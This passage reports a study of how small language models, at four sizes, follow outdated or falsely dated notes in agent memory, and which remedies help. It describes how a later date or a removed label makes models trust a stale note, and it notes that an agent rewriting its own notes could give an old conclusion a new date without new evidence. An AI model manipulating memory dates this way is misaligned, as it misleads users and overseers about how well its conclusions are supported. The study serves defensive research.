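| Stage 3 | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The plain note harmed only the smallest model. Harm to the other three first became statistically detectable at stage 1, though it was still very small for the largest. By stage 2, the larger models did much worse than the smaller ones.

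Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the note separately. When the note was dated later than the current entry, the 4 and 8 billion parameter models followed it 52 and 56 percentage points more often, and the two smaller models followed it 26 and 15 points more often. Dating the note one day later was enough to produce most of this effect. Removing the label that identified it as a note added 23 to 39 points, while attributing it to an official source added only 11 to 14. Putting the note first made the smallest model rely on it more and the two largest rely on it less, but a set of Llama models didn't show this reversal.

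The larger models were better at reading dates, which probably explains why a false date misled them more. Preferring the more recent of two notes is usually sensible, but a date may show when the agent last saved a conclusion, not when anyone last checked it. An agent that rewrites its notes could give an old conclusion a new date without any new evidence for it.

How well the remedies worked also depended on the model's size. When the models saw an outdated and a current entry with nothing to tell them apart, they answered correctly 37 to 49 percent of the time. Adding the source and date of each entry raised this to 90 and 95 percent for the two larger models, but only to 79 and 72 percent for the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models. Removing the outdated entry before the model saw it raised accuracy to at least 95 percent for all four. Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative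 source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

These models are small, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. The problem also occurs outside memory, since the three smaller models followed the same outdated information more often when Hu and Ramachandran presented it as a document. An outdated entry has to be identified before it can be removed. A dependency record like PACMI's can help identify one when the agent learns that a premise has changed, but not when the conclusion was wrong from the start.
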